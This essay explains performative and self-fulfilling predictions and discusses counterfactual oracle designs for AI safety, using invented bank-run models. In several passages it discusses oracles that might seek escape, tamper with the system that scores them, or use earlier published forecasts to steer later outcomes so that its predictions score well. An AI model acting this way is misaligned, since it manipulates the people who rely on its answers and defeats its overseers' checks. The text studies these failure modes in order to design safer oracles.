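# Should a predictor leave out only its present answer, or everything it has published before?

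## What does it mean for a predictor to leave its own influence out?

A published prediction can change the event it is about. Suppose that on the first of each month, a forecaster whom the public trusts publishes a prediction of the share of one bank's deposits that customers will withdraw that month. If the figure is unusually high, some depositors will wonder what the forecaster knows and withdraw their money while they can. Withdrawals that month will then be higher than if the forecaster had published nothing.

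A prediction that makes itself true in this way is a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Merton (1948) coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, and his example was also a bank. His imaginary Last National Bank is sound until a rumour of insolvency spreads in 1932. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton added that the prophet will then cite the failure as proof of having been right from the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this misunderstanding part of the definition. The people involved think their belief reflected the bank's weakness, when in fact the belief caused the weakness. His test is whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, point out a practical problem. Because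 the prediction came true, the people or software that might have corrected it receive no error signal.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. The bank's managers may read a forecast of heavy withdrawals, raise the interest rate on savings, and keep the customers they would have lost. That forecast is self-defeating (Merton's phrase was "suicidal prophecy"). *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes the usual example in the literature from the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, the growers believe him and use their land for something else, and there is no glut.

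Machine-learning researchers study both directions under the name performative prediction, meaning a prediction that changes the outcome or the data it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a lender that charges more interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. It also describes a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road stops being the fastest. The forecast fails even though the drivers are not trying to trick anyone.

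A simple formula will do for most of what follows:

outcome = s + b × prediction

Here s is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the predictor, and b is the feedback strength, or how much the outcome moves per unit of prediction. If s is 10% of deposits and b is 0.5, customers withdraw 15% when the forecaster publishes 10%. A higher prediction raises the outcome if b is positive and lowers it if b is negative. b is zero for Halley's comet, Merton's example of something that forecasts do not affect.

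### Why designers of safe AI care

In the literature on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The hope is that people could control such a system more easily than one that acts in the world directly. More recently, in 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI, a system that would form theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. They want it to help with research and to act as a check on AI agents that people have less reason to trust.

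Both systems would affect the world through their answers. Suppose that developers ask an oracle the question about the bank every month, and reward it according to how close its figure comes to what customers then withdraw. A figure of 10% might come true because it keeps depositors calm, and a figure of 95% might come true because it starts a run. Both answers would score equally well, and if a run is easier to predict exactly, training will favour the answer that empties the bank, even if the oracle has no malice. An obvious remedy is to ask the oracle what customers would withdraw if it had no influence on them. But an oracle that has been answering for years has influenced customers through its earlier answers as well as its present one.

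### Can a published prediction be right at all?

Economists argued about a related problem long before anybody proposed an oracle. According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern held in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. Correcting a forecast for the public's reaction did not seem to help, because the public would react to the corrected forecast too, and so on without end.

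The bank example shows how bad this can get. Suppose s is 10% again, but the managers overreact to bad news, so b is −1.5. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the managers panic and offer customers such generous incentives that nobody withdraws anything. A forecaster who anticipates this publishes 0% instead. The managers then do nothing, and customers withdraw 10% of deposits, which matches the original forecast.

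Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts published the same year, showed that a forecast can be correct even when publishing it changes what people do. A graph of bank withdrawals illustrates this. The horizontal axis is the share of deposits that the forecaster might predict customers will withdraw, and the vertical axis is the share they would withdraw after reading the forecast. Both axes run from 0 to 1. Each possible forecast has one point above it, and these points form a curve. Wherever the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the forecast equals the actual withdrawals.

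A curve with no breaks must meet the diagonal somewhere, because it starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. At the left edge the published figure is 0, and withdrawals cannot be negative. At the right edge the figure is 1, and customers cannot withdraw more than everything. The point where the curve meets the diagonal is a fixed point, or self-consistent answer, which is still correct once the forecaster has announced it. With the panicky managers this point is 4%, because publishing 4% sets off a reaction that takes 6 points off the original 10, leaving 4. Both 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

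The theorem does not guarantee that a forecaster who keeps correcting will reach the crossing, and the one who swings between 10% and 0% never does. Buck's discussion of the result started from this regress, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) complained in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood the theorem. The theorem also allows more than one crossing. If a bank's depositors ignore low figures and rush to withdraw their money at high ones, the curve may cross the diagonal at 10%, 40% and 95%, and any of these figures would be correct if published.

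Finding a crossing also takes a lot of knowledge. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that the forecaster in the 1954 model must know the whole curve, including how far people will believe the forecast, and that the correct figure depends on how far they believe it. His own model also covers situations like bank runs, where people do whatever they expect others to do. In these situations, if people fully believe the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even when a correct private one does not.

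Most objections to the theorem dispute its assumption that the curve is unbroken. Harel collects several. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so the quantity to predict isn't continuous. Shoppers treat $40 as a different sort of price from $39.99. The point about small numbers hardly matters for a bank with a hundred thousand depositors, but sudden jumps do. If the government guarantees all deposits whenever the forecast passes 30%, the curve may run above the diagonal up to that figure and then drop straight below it without crossing it. Harel also thinks that some reactions are too inventive for anyone to draw the curve in advance. If the world is told that an asteroid will strike in a hundred days, for example, an engineer may invent a machine that stops it. In economics, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically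 correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo handles the problem of jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast whenever the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely whenever it is higher, so no single forecast is right. But a forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is right on average, though not on each occasion. Perdomo proves that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts of this kind from data, however abruptly the public's response changes, as long as the outcome stays within fixed bounds.

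In the same example, the randomising forecaster has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible here. Announcing 0% or 100% instead reduces the error to 0.01, because the event then happens 1% or 99% of the time, respectively. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events and not merely match them. Someone designing an oracle would see these scores as a warning, since the forecasts that score best largely determine the outcome themselves.

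### Three ways to leave the influence out

The economists of 1954 wanted a forecast that would be right with its own influence included, which differs from the forecast that leaves this influence out. In the first version of the bank, with s at 10% and b at 0.5, the self-consistent forecast is 20%. A forecaster who publishes 20% will be right, but publishing it will have doubled withdrawals from 10% to 20%.

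Leaving out a predictor's influence requires comparing the world with one in which that influence is missing. Buck did this by asking what would have happened had a prediction stayed private. Harel distrusts this comparison because nobody can observe the other world, and prefers to compare a theory's record before people believed it with its record afterwards. His method suits a newly published theory. It is harder to apply to a forecaster who has been publishing for ten years, because the "before" is ten years old and the bank has changed since then. Buck's comparison is also incomplete in this case, because it removes one prediction at a time and leaves the forecaster's other predictions in place.

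The standard set-up in performative prediction has no memory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, so the world responds to each model as if it were the first that anyone had deployed. (They treat a version with memory separately.) Depositors do remember earlier forecasts, so the bank example has to include them. Suppose that a machine-learning system produces the monthly forecasts, that two older models did this for ten years, and that a third took over in January. The numbers here are invented. Without any forecasts, customers would withdraw 10% this month. Lingering nervousness from the older models' forecasts adds 3 percentage points, and the current model's forecasts since January have added 2 more. With b still at 0.5, a forecaster who left nothing out would have to publish 30% to be right.

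**Excluding the present answer** means predicting what would happen if nobody read this month's figure or drew any conclusion from its absence. All earlier figures stay as they were, so depositors still remember last month's figure, still trust the forecaster as much as they did, and have already moved whatever money earlier forecasts led them to move. The answer under this definition is 15%. A counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when its answer has been randomly destroyed before anyone could read it, aims at this kind of prediction.

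**Excluding the current model's answers** removes everything the third model has published since January. If it is now October, the imagined world diverges from the real one nine months ago, and the answer is 13%. We have to decide what replaced the model. The simplest assumption is that the monthly figure stopped in January, but the second model could instead have kept publishing, and its extra forecasts would have had their own effects. Either way, ten years of older forecasts remain, along with the trust they earned and the withdrawal records they helped to shape, which the third model learned from.

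**Excluding the whole history** means predicting what would happen if the system, including its two older models, had never published any answer. The result is the untouched outcome, 10% in this example. This requires much more imagination than the other exclusions. Without ten years of forecasts, the bank might hold less cash or have different customers, and the public might have come to trust a rival forecaster instead. The predictor must also leave out the system's reputation and the forecasts' effects on the data, since every withdrawal record from those ten years comes from a month when depositors could read a forecast.

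## If only the present answer is erased, what remains of the earlier ones?

One way to learn what depositors would do without this month's figure is to destroy the figure now and then, before anyone reads it, and see what happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built the counterfactual oracle on this idea. They deliberately assumed the worst about the system. Their imaginary oracle has unlimited intelligence, gets its highest reward for escaping from its confinement, and knows at least one answer that would persuade people to release it. Switching it off before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to give that answer, but it would also make the oracle useless. Their design therefore separates the answers that people read from the answers that earn a reward:

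1. Someone asks the oracle about a quantity F that an automated system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random process decides, with some small probability, to erase the answer. This event is called E.
4. If E does not happen, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. The automated system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and gives a reward that depends on how close the answer was.

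As a formula, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E equals 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score to an oracle that reports its true expectation. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice. Since only erased answers can earn anything, the oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

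An unread answer cannot change what people do, so E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every possible answer o. The design thus prevents the present answer from affecting the outcome on which it is scored. The oracle in the earlier example could start a bank run by announcing 95%, but in months when depositors read the figure, the run adds nothing to its score. In a month when the figure is erased, there is no run, customers withdraw perhaps 10%, and the oracle gets a terrible score for answering 95%.

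The design works only for questions that the automated system can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, where the answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", a model that the system uses to choose its answer. The operators then don't have to throw away real answers, but the forecast for a month in which the answer goes unread is only as accurate as the model.

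Armstrong and O'Rourke also ran a small experiment in which they trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw the prediction, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on public predictions did not, because it was still predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw its predictions.

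This experiment confirms that erasure can train a predictor to leave out its present answer. It doesn't test what happens with earlier answers, because earlier predictions don't affect the fictional companies. The company that makes 6 after an erasure does so no matter how many public predictions came before.

### The history on both sides of the equation

A later version of the design does include the past. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, drops the reward and describes an oracle that simply predicts the next item in a sequence. At step n it has a history

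h(n−1) = o(0), p(1), o(1), …, p(n−1), o(n−1)

where each o is an observation (the letter no longer stands for the answer) and each p is one of the oracle's own predictions. The history also contains a special mark, e, wherever a past prediction was erased. The oracle has to give the best prediction of o(n) on the assumption that the next mark is an e. In the bank example, it looks at all past withdrawals, all past forecasts and all past erasures, and predicts this month's withdrawals as if nobody will read this month's forecast.

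If the operators have set the system up well and no information leaks out, the observation after an erasure does not depend on the erased prediction. Armstrong's condition is that, for every observation o(n), every history h(n−1) and every pair of predictions p(n) and p′(n),

P(o(n) | h(n−1), e, p(n)) = P(o(n) | h(n−1), e, p′(n))

The two sides of the condition differ only in the present prediction and share the same history, including every earlier prediction that people read. The condition does not require the probabilities to stay the same if that history changes. It holds even if depositors are still panicking about last month's forecast, as long as this month's unread forecast makes no difference.

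Armstrong sketches a more general version for systems that act as well as answer. The designer names the routes of influence to ban, b, and chooses a default action, â. The system then picks the action a that gives the highest value of

Σ P(b = β | a(n) = â, h(n−1)) × E[S(o(n), a) | b = β, a(n) = a, h(n−1)]

with the sum running over every possible state β of the banned routes. In words, the system compares actions as if the banned routes were behaving the way they would after the default action. For an oracle, the banned route is people reading the prediction. Here too both factors take h(n−1) as given, so a designer can ban as many routes as they like from the present action to the present outcome without removing anything that happened earlier.

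### A bank that remembers last month

A small model shows how much this leaves in. It is illustrative, and its numbers are invented and differ from those of the earlier bank examples. Suppose that withdrawals, as a percentage of deposits, are

withdrawals = 10 + 0.3 × this month's forecast + 0.4 × last month's forecast

and that an erased forecast counts as 0. The stable signal s is 10. The feedback strength b is 0.3 for this month's forecast, and depositors' memory of last month's adds another 0.4.

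If a forecaster leaves nothing out and publishes only self-consistent figures, this month's forecast equals last month's once the forecasts stop changing. The forecast p must then satisfy p = 10 + 0.7p, which gives 33.3. Customers withdraw 33.3% every month, as forecast.

If we erase only this month's forecast in that world, depositors still remember last month's forecast of 33.3%, so they withdraw 10 + 0.4 × 33.3 = 23.3%. If no forecast had ever been published, they would have withdrawn 10%. Erasing this month's forecast therefore removes 10 percentage points of the forecaster's influence and leaves 13.3.

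Armstrong suggests that such an oracle could also measure how manipulative a prediction might be, by comparing the oracle's predictions with and without the assumption of erasure. In this model, the difference is 33.3 − 23.3 = 10 points. That figure would exclude the larger part of the influence, which comes from last month.

The figures change if the forecaster is a counterfactual oracle from the beginning. In the first month, customers have no earlier forecast to remember, so the oracle correctly predicts that they would withdraw 10% if nobody read its answer. People do read it, and they withdraw 13%. In the second month, customers remember the forecast of 10%, so the oracle predicts 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14%. Its next two forecasts are 15.6% and 16.2%. If erasures are rare, the forecasts settle at 16.7%, where p = 10 + 0.4p. Actual withdrawals are then 10 + 0.7 × 16.7 = 21.7%.

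| Situation | Forecast | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts ever | none | 10 |
| Self-consistent forecaster, ordinary month | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Self-consistent forecaster, one answer erased | 33.3 (unread) | 23.3 |
| Counterfactual oracle, ordinary month | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| Counterfactual oracle, one answer erased | 16.7 (unread) | 16.7 |

The last row confirms that the oracle's answer of 16.7 is exactly right for the question it was trained on. That answer is well below the self-consistent 33.3, so excluding the present answer has a large effect, but it is still two-thirds higher than the untouched outcome. Of the 21.7% that customers withdraw in an ordinary month, the oracle leaves out the 5 points that come from this month's forecast but includes the 6.7 that come from last month's, because it treats them as part of the world.

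More frequent erasures would help a little. If the random process erases one forecast in ten, the average forecast falls to 15.6, and if it erases half of them, the average falls to 12.5. The average reaches 10 only if the process erases every answer, and then nobody is reading the forecasts.

Because these depositors remember only one month, erasing two forecasts in a row would also reveal the untouched outcome. If each forecast has a one in twenty chance of erasure, this happens about once every 33 years. Real depositors have longer memories, so the operators would need longer runs of erasures. They could arrange these runs deliberately, or keep a holdout set of cases that they always handle without the forecast, but both go beyond erasing single answers.

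### Is the unread world the right one to ask about?

The forecast of 16.7% may look odd to a bank manager who keeps seeing withdrawals of 21.7%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, thinks the oracle is being asked the wrong question. People consult an oracle because they intend to read the answer, so an answer that assumes they won't "describes the wrong world". He would rather ask what will happen once they have read the answer.

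That question can have several correct answers, as it did for the bank whose curve crossed the diagonal at three points. Heitzig argues that if a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and the oracle picks one of several correct answers, it is making a decision about her company. He therefore wants the oracle to report a range of values, determined by a rule fixed in advance. In simple cases, where a higher figure never lowers the outcome and the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to its individual values, one end of the range is what would happen if the oracle gave no answer. The other end is the self-consistent figure reached by starting there and repeatedly correcting the forecast for its own effect.

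For the bank, the range in a month after a forecast of 16.7 is 16.7 to 23.8. This gives the manager a better idea of what customers will do than the single figure does, but it is no closer to the untouched outcome, because last month's forecast raised both ends. Heitzig and Armstrong disagree about the present answer, but both take the earlier ones as given.

Whether Heitzig is right about the present answer depends on how the reader will use it. A manager deciding how much cash to hold tomorrow needs to know what customers will do after reading the forecast, but one looking for dangers to prevent may be better off with a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the second point, noting that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to become self-negating.

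### How old answers persist

The model uses a single number, 0.4, for everything that carries over from last month. In practice, an old answer can survive in several ways, some of which last much longer than a month.

The most durable effects of earlier predictions are the decisions people have already based on them. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* distinguishes a prediction from the decision based on it, and notes that the decision helps cause the outcome. For example, a prediction of high unemployment risk can fulfil itself, and a prediction of low risk from pneumonia can mislead the staff who decide which patients to treat first. Erasing a later prediction does not reverse such decisions. A depositor who closed her account after reading a forecast in March is no longer a customer in October, even if she has forgotten the forecast. If the bank sold its long-term loans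 in March to raise cash, it does not get them back if nobody reads the October forecast.

Earlier answers also change what readers believe about both the bank and the forecaster. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, describes a teacher who might avoid warning students that they will fail, because students would stop believing the warnings if too many proved false. Readers' trust in a forecaster similarly affects how strongly they respond to its next answer. If they already trust the forecaster, even an erasure they know about may be informative, since some will wonder what the missing figure was.

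A forecast published in March also affects the withdrawals the bank records for March, and the oracle uses those records to predict October. The sequence version marks each past erasure, so the oracle can distinguish the months that had a published forecast, but the marks don't change the recorded withdrawals to what they would have been without the forecasts. If someone replaced every past forecast in the history with an e, the withdrawals would still be those of depositors who had read the forecasts, and the oracle would be predicting from a history that never happened. Whether anyone can reconstruct the missing history is a separate and harder problem.

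Finally, a rival forecaster may have trained its model on ten years of the oracle's published figures, or on the withdrawals that followed them. If people read the rival's forecast in a month when the oracle's answer is erased, the oracle's earlier answers still reach them indirectly.

### Several oracles, each erased separately

Other predictors cause problems even if they have learned nothing from the past. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a simple case, in which an oracle's answer is erased and its operators, who still have no answer, may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the operators must not do this. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the two answers, the operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F with neither oracle's influence. But the first oracle may predict that people will read the second oracle's answer, and so give E(F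 | E₁) instead.

In the bank example, if we ignore last month's forecast, withdrawals are 10 + 0.3 × this month's published forecast. The second oracle, which is the last resort, predicts 10. Whenever the first oracle's answer is erased, people read that 10 and withdraw 13%, so the first oracle learns to predict 13. With a third oracle behind these two, the front one would learn to predict 13.9. With more replacements, the front oracle's answer approaches 14.3, the self-consistent forecast that erasure was supposed to avoid.

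Not every question has this problem. *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle a…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes someone who will succeed at a task unless an oracle tells them they will fail. The last oracle predicts success, the person succeeds, and so the oracle before it correctly predicts success too. The arrangement is harmless here because, unlike in the bank example, the outcome is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer.

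In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes extend the objection to oracles that belong to different organisations. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle, and both companies ask about the price of semiconductors. OpenAI's oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but it accounts for people seeing DeepMind's. DeepMind's oracle does the reverse, so each adjusts to the other. Rubi and Johannes conclude that the two can only settle at a fixed point, which is where a single ordinary oracle would also have ended up.

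This conclusion is right if one published answer is enough to produce the whole effect. If depositors respond to the average of whatever forecasts they can find, erasing one of two identical forecasts changes nothing, and both oracles settle at 14.3. But less of the effect remains if each forecast has a separate influence. If each of the two adds 0.15 points of withdrawals per point of forecast, erasing one leaves only the other's influence, and both oracles settle at 11.8. With ten oracles that share the same total influence of 0.3, the figure rises to 13.7. So leaving out an oracle's own answer matters less when there are more forecasters.

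One reply from online discussions is to have the oracles share their erasures. They would all use the same random number generator in the same way, so that on some occasions nobody reads any of their answers, and they would learn only from those occasions. In the example, customers would then withdraw 10% in every scored month, and all of the oracles would learn to predict 10%.

Sharing would solve this version of the problem, but rival companies would have to agree on a schedule and all go without answers at the same time. A company whose answer has just been erased would have a strong reason to look for a forecaster outside the agreement. Operators could also break the arrangement by accident. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who really want an answer tend to rephrase the question or break it into parts. The answers to these related questions reveal much of what was erased, and the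 oracle then trains on an outcome that its own predictions helped to produce.

October's shared erasure also leaves everybody's September answers in place, so if we put those back into the model, with a combined weight of 0.4, the oracles settle at 16.7 again. Rubi and Johannes think the only way to avoid fixed points altogether is for each oracle to predict a world in which oracles do not and cannot exist. They add that nobody knows how to train for this, since no erasure, however well coordinated, produces an outcome from such a world.

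### What training on random occasions teaches

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) describes the counterfactual design as a form of supervised learning, the ordinary kind of machine learning in which a training procedure compares a model's output with a correct answer, called a label, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Erasing an answer means choosing that occasion as a training example. The model keeps learning while it is in use, and nobody looks at its output on a training occasion until the label has arrived.

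Dai takes the random selection from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents it as a remedy for two weaknesses of systems that engineers train once and then deploy. The world changes until the training data no longer fit it, and the data contain accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. If the random choice comes after the model has given its answer, and the model cannot predict the choice, the occasions used for training cannot differ noticeably from the rest. A model that does well on the erased occasions must then also do well at predicting, on the others, what would have happened if no one had read its answer.

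This guarantee is also why earlier answers still influence the labels. The erased months are a fair sample of all months, and almost all months follow one in which depositors read a forecast. Dai says the oracle must have no causal influence on the labels. Taken literally, this would rule out the influence of all earlier forecasts too, because September's forecast helped cause the withdrawals that serve as October's label. But his procedure withholds only the oracle's current output, until the score is computed.

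Critics in a later online discussion also questioned whether training on unread answers prevents self-fulfilling ones, since a sufficiently capable system could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling predictions exist, even if it never met one in training. Such a system might plausibly know this, but knowing that a forecast can fulfil itself is different from having a reason to give one. Suppose the bank's oracle published 23.8%, the self-consistent figure for a month that follows a forecast of 16.7%. Since it cannot tell in advance which months' answers will be randomly erased, it would sometimes give the same answer in an erased month, when customers withdraw 16.7%, and training would correct the error of 7.1 points. This protection is weaker if the oracle can guess when an erasure is coming, and it is slow if erasures are rare. If one month in a hundred is erased, the average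 wait for a correction is more than eight years.

Dai became less confident as he discussed his post in the comments. He had written that if a secure automated system did nothing but measure the distance between the output and the label, the oracle could neither cheat nor make self-confirming predictions. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that the scoring system is a physical object in the oracle's world, and that an oracle looking for a good score might find a way to tamper with it. Christiano answered that the training procedure does not reward tampering, so the real concern is whether training produces a system with the intended aim. Dai first thought it would be enough for the oracle to minimise its true error rather than its recorded error. He then noticed that such an oracle could still reduce its true error by breaking out and changing the event it was predicting.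 To be safe, it would have to minimise its error while treating the event as something it could not influence, even when it could. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and was unsure how to make training produce one.

Even without a breakout, an oracle could influence the events on which its later answers are scored. Under the independence condition, an erased October forecast cannot affect October's withdrawals, but September's published forecast still can. In the bank model, each point of September's forecast moves October's withdrawals by 0.4 points. An oracle that aimed at good scores over many months could therefore satisfy the condition every time and still publish figures that would make later months easier to predict.

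Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by treating each question as a separate episode, with a reward that depends on nothing that happens afterwards. Commenters on Dai's post discussed whether real training methods keep to that boundary. Christiano said that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, on good performance within a single episode. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave population-based training as an exception. It trains many models side by side and keeps the best performers, so it can select a model whose earlier answers made its later questions easier. He thought ordinary training might also produce such a model, if a system whose goals extend beyond the current question happens to be simpler than one whose goals end there.

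## How does a predictor's reputation change what its next answer does?

In the bank model so far, each point of this month's forecast moved withdrawals by 0.3 points, regardless of who published it or how accurate they had been. Real depositors would react more strongly to a forecaster who had been right for ten years than to a stranger. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) write in *Performative Prediction* that Morgenstern knew in 1928 that a forecast's influence depends on the forecaster's authority and reach, and on whether the forecaster has a monopoly or competes with others. Their example is a traffic service used by millions of drivers, which would affect the roads less if a rival took some of its users.

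Reputation is the trust readers place in a system because of its earlier answers and what people say about them. In the formula outcome = s + b × prediction, a better reputation makes the feedback strength b larger in magnitude, whether b is positive or negative. Reputation also carries over from one answer to the next. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare performative prediction with memory to a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. For a forecaster, that situation includes how much readers trust it.

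### How trust makes a second answer come true

Suppose the forecaster now announces the probability p of a run on the bank this month, instead of a share of deposits. Readers give the announcement a weight t between 0 and 1. If t × p is at least 0.3, depositors panic and the probability of a run is 0.9. Otherwise it is 0.1. These numbers are invented.

A little-known forecaster has a t of 0.3. If it announces 0.9, t × p is only 0.27, so depositors stay calm and the forecast is badly wrong. If it announces 0.1, they also stay calm and the forecast is right, so 0.1 is the only self-consistent answer.

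After some successful years, t has risen to 0.5. An announcement of 0.1 is still right, but an announcement of 0.9 now makes t × p equal 0.45, so depositors panic and the probability of a run becomes 0.9, as announced. The bank is as sound as before, but the forecaster's past success has made 0.9 a second self-fulfilling answer. This happens once t reaches one third.

| Trust, t | Lowest announcement that causes panic | Self-consistent answers |
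|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

This matters for any training method that rewards accuracy. When t is 0.3, announcing 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.73, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1, so training would quickly discourage the alarming answer. When t is 0.5, both answers have an expected squared error of 0.09. Erasing this month's forecast does not lower t, because the forecaster earned that trust with earlier answers that people read.

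The second answer depends on the sudden jump in depositors' behaviour. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes a smoother reaction, in which the probability of an event drifts towards the forecast:

new probability = b × forecast + (1 − b) × old probability

For any b below 1, the old probability is the only self-consistent forecast here, so more trust does not create a second one. Reputation creates new self-fulfilling answers only where people's reaction to the forecast is steep enough. A bank run is a likely case, since each depositor has more reason to withdraw when others do.

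### What readers make of a missing forecast

A counterfactual oracle learns from months in which nobody read its answer. If depositors treat a missing forecast as a forecast of zero, they stay calm in those months, and the oracle learns to announce 0.1. In that case, erasure leads to the harmless answer, even though t is still 0.5.

But depositors who have seen a figure every month for ten years will notice when one is missing, and may guess at the reason. Suppose they suspect that the missing figure was 0.7. If t is 0.3, the suspicion has a weight of 0.21 and nothing happens. If t is 0.5, it has a weight of 0.35 and they panic. Staying silent is therefore safe for an unknown forecaster but may start a run if depositors trust the forecaster.

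Training then makes things worse, because runs happen in 90% of the erased months and the oracle correctly learns to announce 0.9. In all the other months, depositors read that figure and panic as well. If nobody had ever published a forecast, depositors would have no silence to interpret, and the probability of a run would be 0.1. Armstrong's independence condition still holds, because the content of the erased forecast doesn't affect what depositors do. They react to its absence because of the answers published earlier.

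Readers interpret a missing answer according to why answers usually go missing. If they know that a random process erases one forecast in twenty, regardless of content, a missing forecast gives them no reason to suspect anything unusual. But if they know that an oracle refuses to publish a forecast whenever it would be 0.9, and only then, they can infer 0.9 from a refusal.

Random erasures can make an oracle's refusals less revealing. Suppose the oracle would forecast 0.9 in one month out of a hundred but refuses to answer each time, while a random process erases one in twenty of its ordinary forecasts of 0.1. About 17% of the missing forecasts would then be 0.9, and the average missing forecast would be 0.23, which is too low to cause panic even if readers trust the oracle completely. This calculation assumes that readers know about the random process and believe the operators' account of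 it, which also depends on reputation.

None of the studies cited here tests how people react to a forecaster's silence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, from predictions that people knew about but couldn't see. Participants could take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more.

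In a study of 601 people, between 42% and 45% of those who believed an AI had predicted their choice gave up a guaranteed dollar, compared with 15% of those who believed a random generator had filled the box. The "AI" had not actually predicted anything. So people can change their behaviour because they believe a prediction exists, without learning what it is. The study doesn't show that depositors would panic over a missing bank forecast, because the hidden prediction determined what participants would be paid, and a missing forecast has no such direct effect.

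### Successes that the forecaster helped to cause

Readers usually decide how far to trust a forecaster by checking whether its forecasts came true. Suppose their trust, t, moves one twentieth of the way towards 1 whenever the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens, and one twentieth of the way towards 0 whenever it doesn't. If t starts at 0.3 and the forecaster announces 0.1 every month, t will reach 0.51 after seven calm months.

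If it keeps announcing 0.1, it will be right in 90% of months, and its average t will approach 0.9. If it switches to 0.9, it will also be right in 90% of months and earn the same trust. But eight in nine of the runs it predicts would not have happened if it had stayed with 0.1. Readers count them all as successes and become more likely to panic at the next warning. If the predictor is a language model, articles praising these successes might also end up in its successor's training data.

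The smoother formula has a similar problem. Suppose the old probability of a run is 10% and a mistaken forecaster announces 50%. If b is 0.3, the probability rises to 22%, and the forecast is 28 points too high. If b is 0.8, it rises to 42%, and the forecast is 8 points too high. The more trusted forecaster makes a run more likely with the same mistake, but its record looks better.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe in *When Predictions Shape Reality* how doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment if a model predicts that a patient will probably die. The patient's death then appears to confirm the prediction. A record can also make a useful predictor look worse than it is. They describe hospitals that predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge, and arrange extra care for them. If the care works, these patients stay at home and the warnings look like false alarms. A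 hospital that judged the model only by its record might stop acting on the warnings that had helped patients most.

Some records are also too short to prove much, even if the forecaster had no influence on the outcomes. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to provide much evidence of forecasting skill. If 32 people each predicted five two-candidate elections by tossing a coin, we should expect one of them to get all five right. That person might then have enough of a reputation to influence the sixth election.

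### Would a stricter test of accuracy help?

A natural response is to examine the record more closely. The forecasts that Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind only needed to match outcomes on average. Perdomo uses a much stricter condition, called performative multicalibration:

|E[c(x, p) × (y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c

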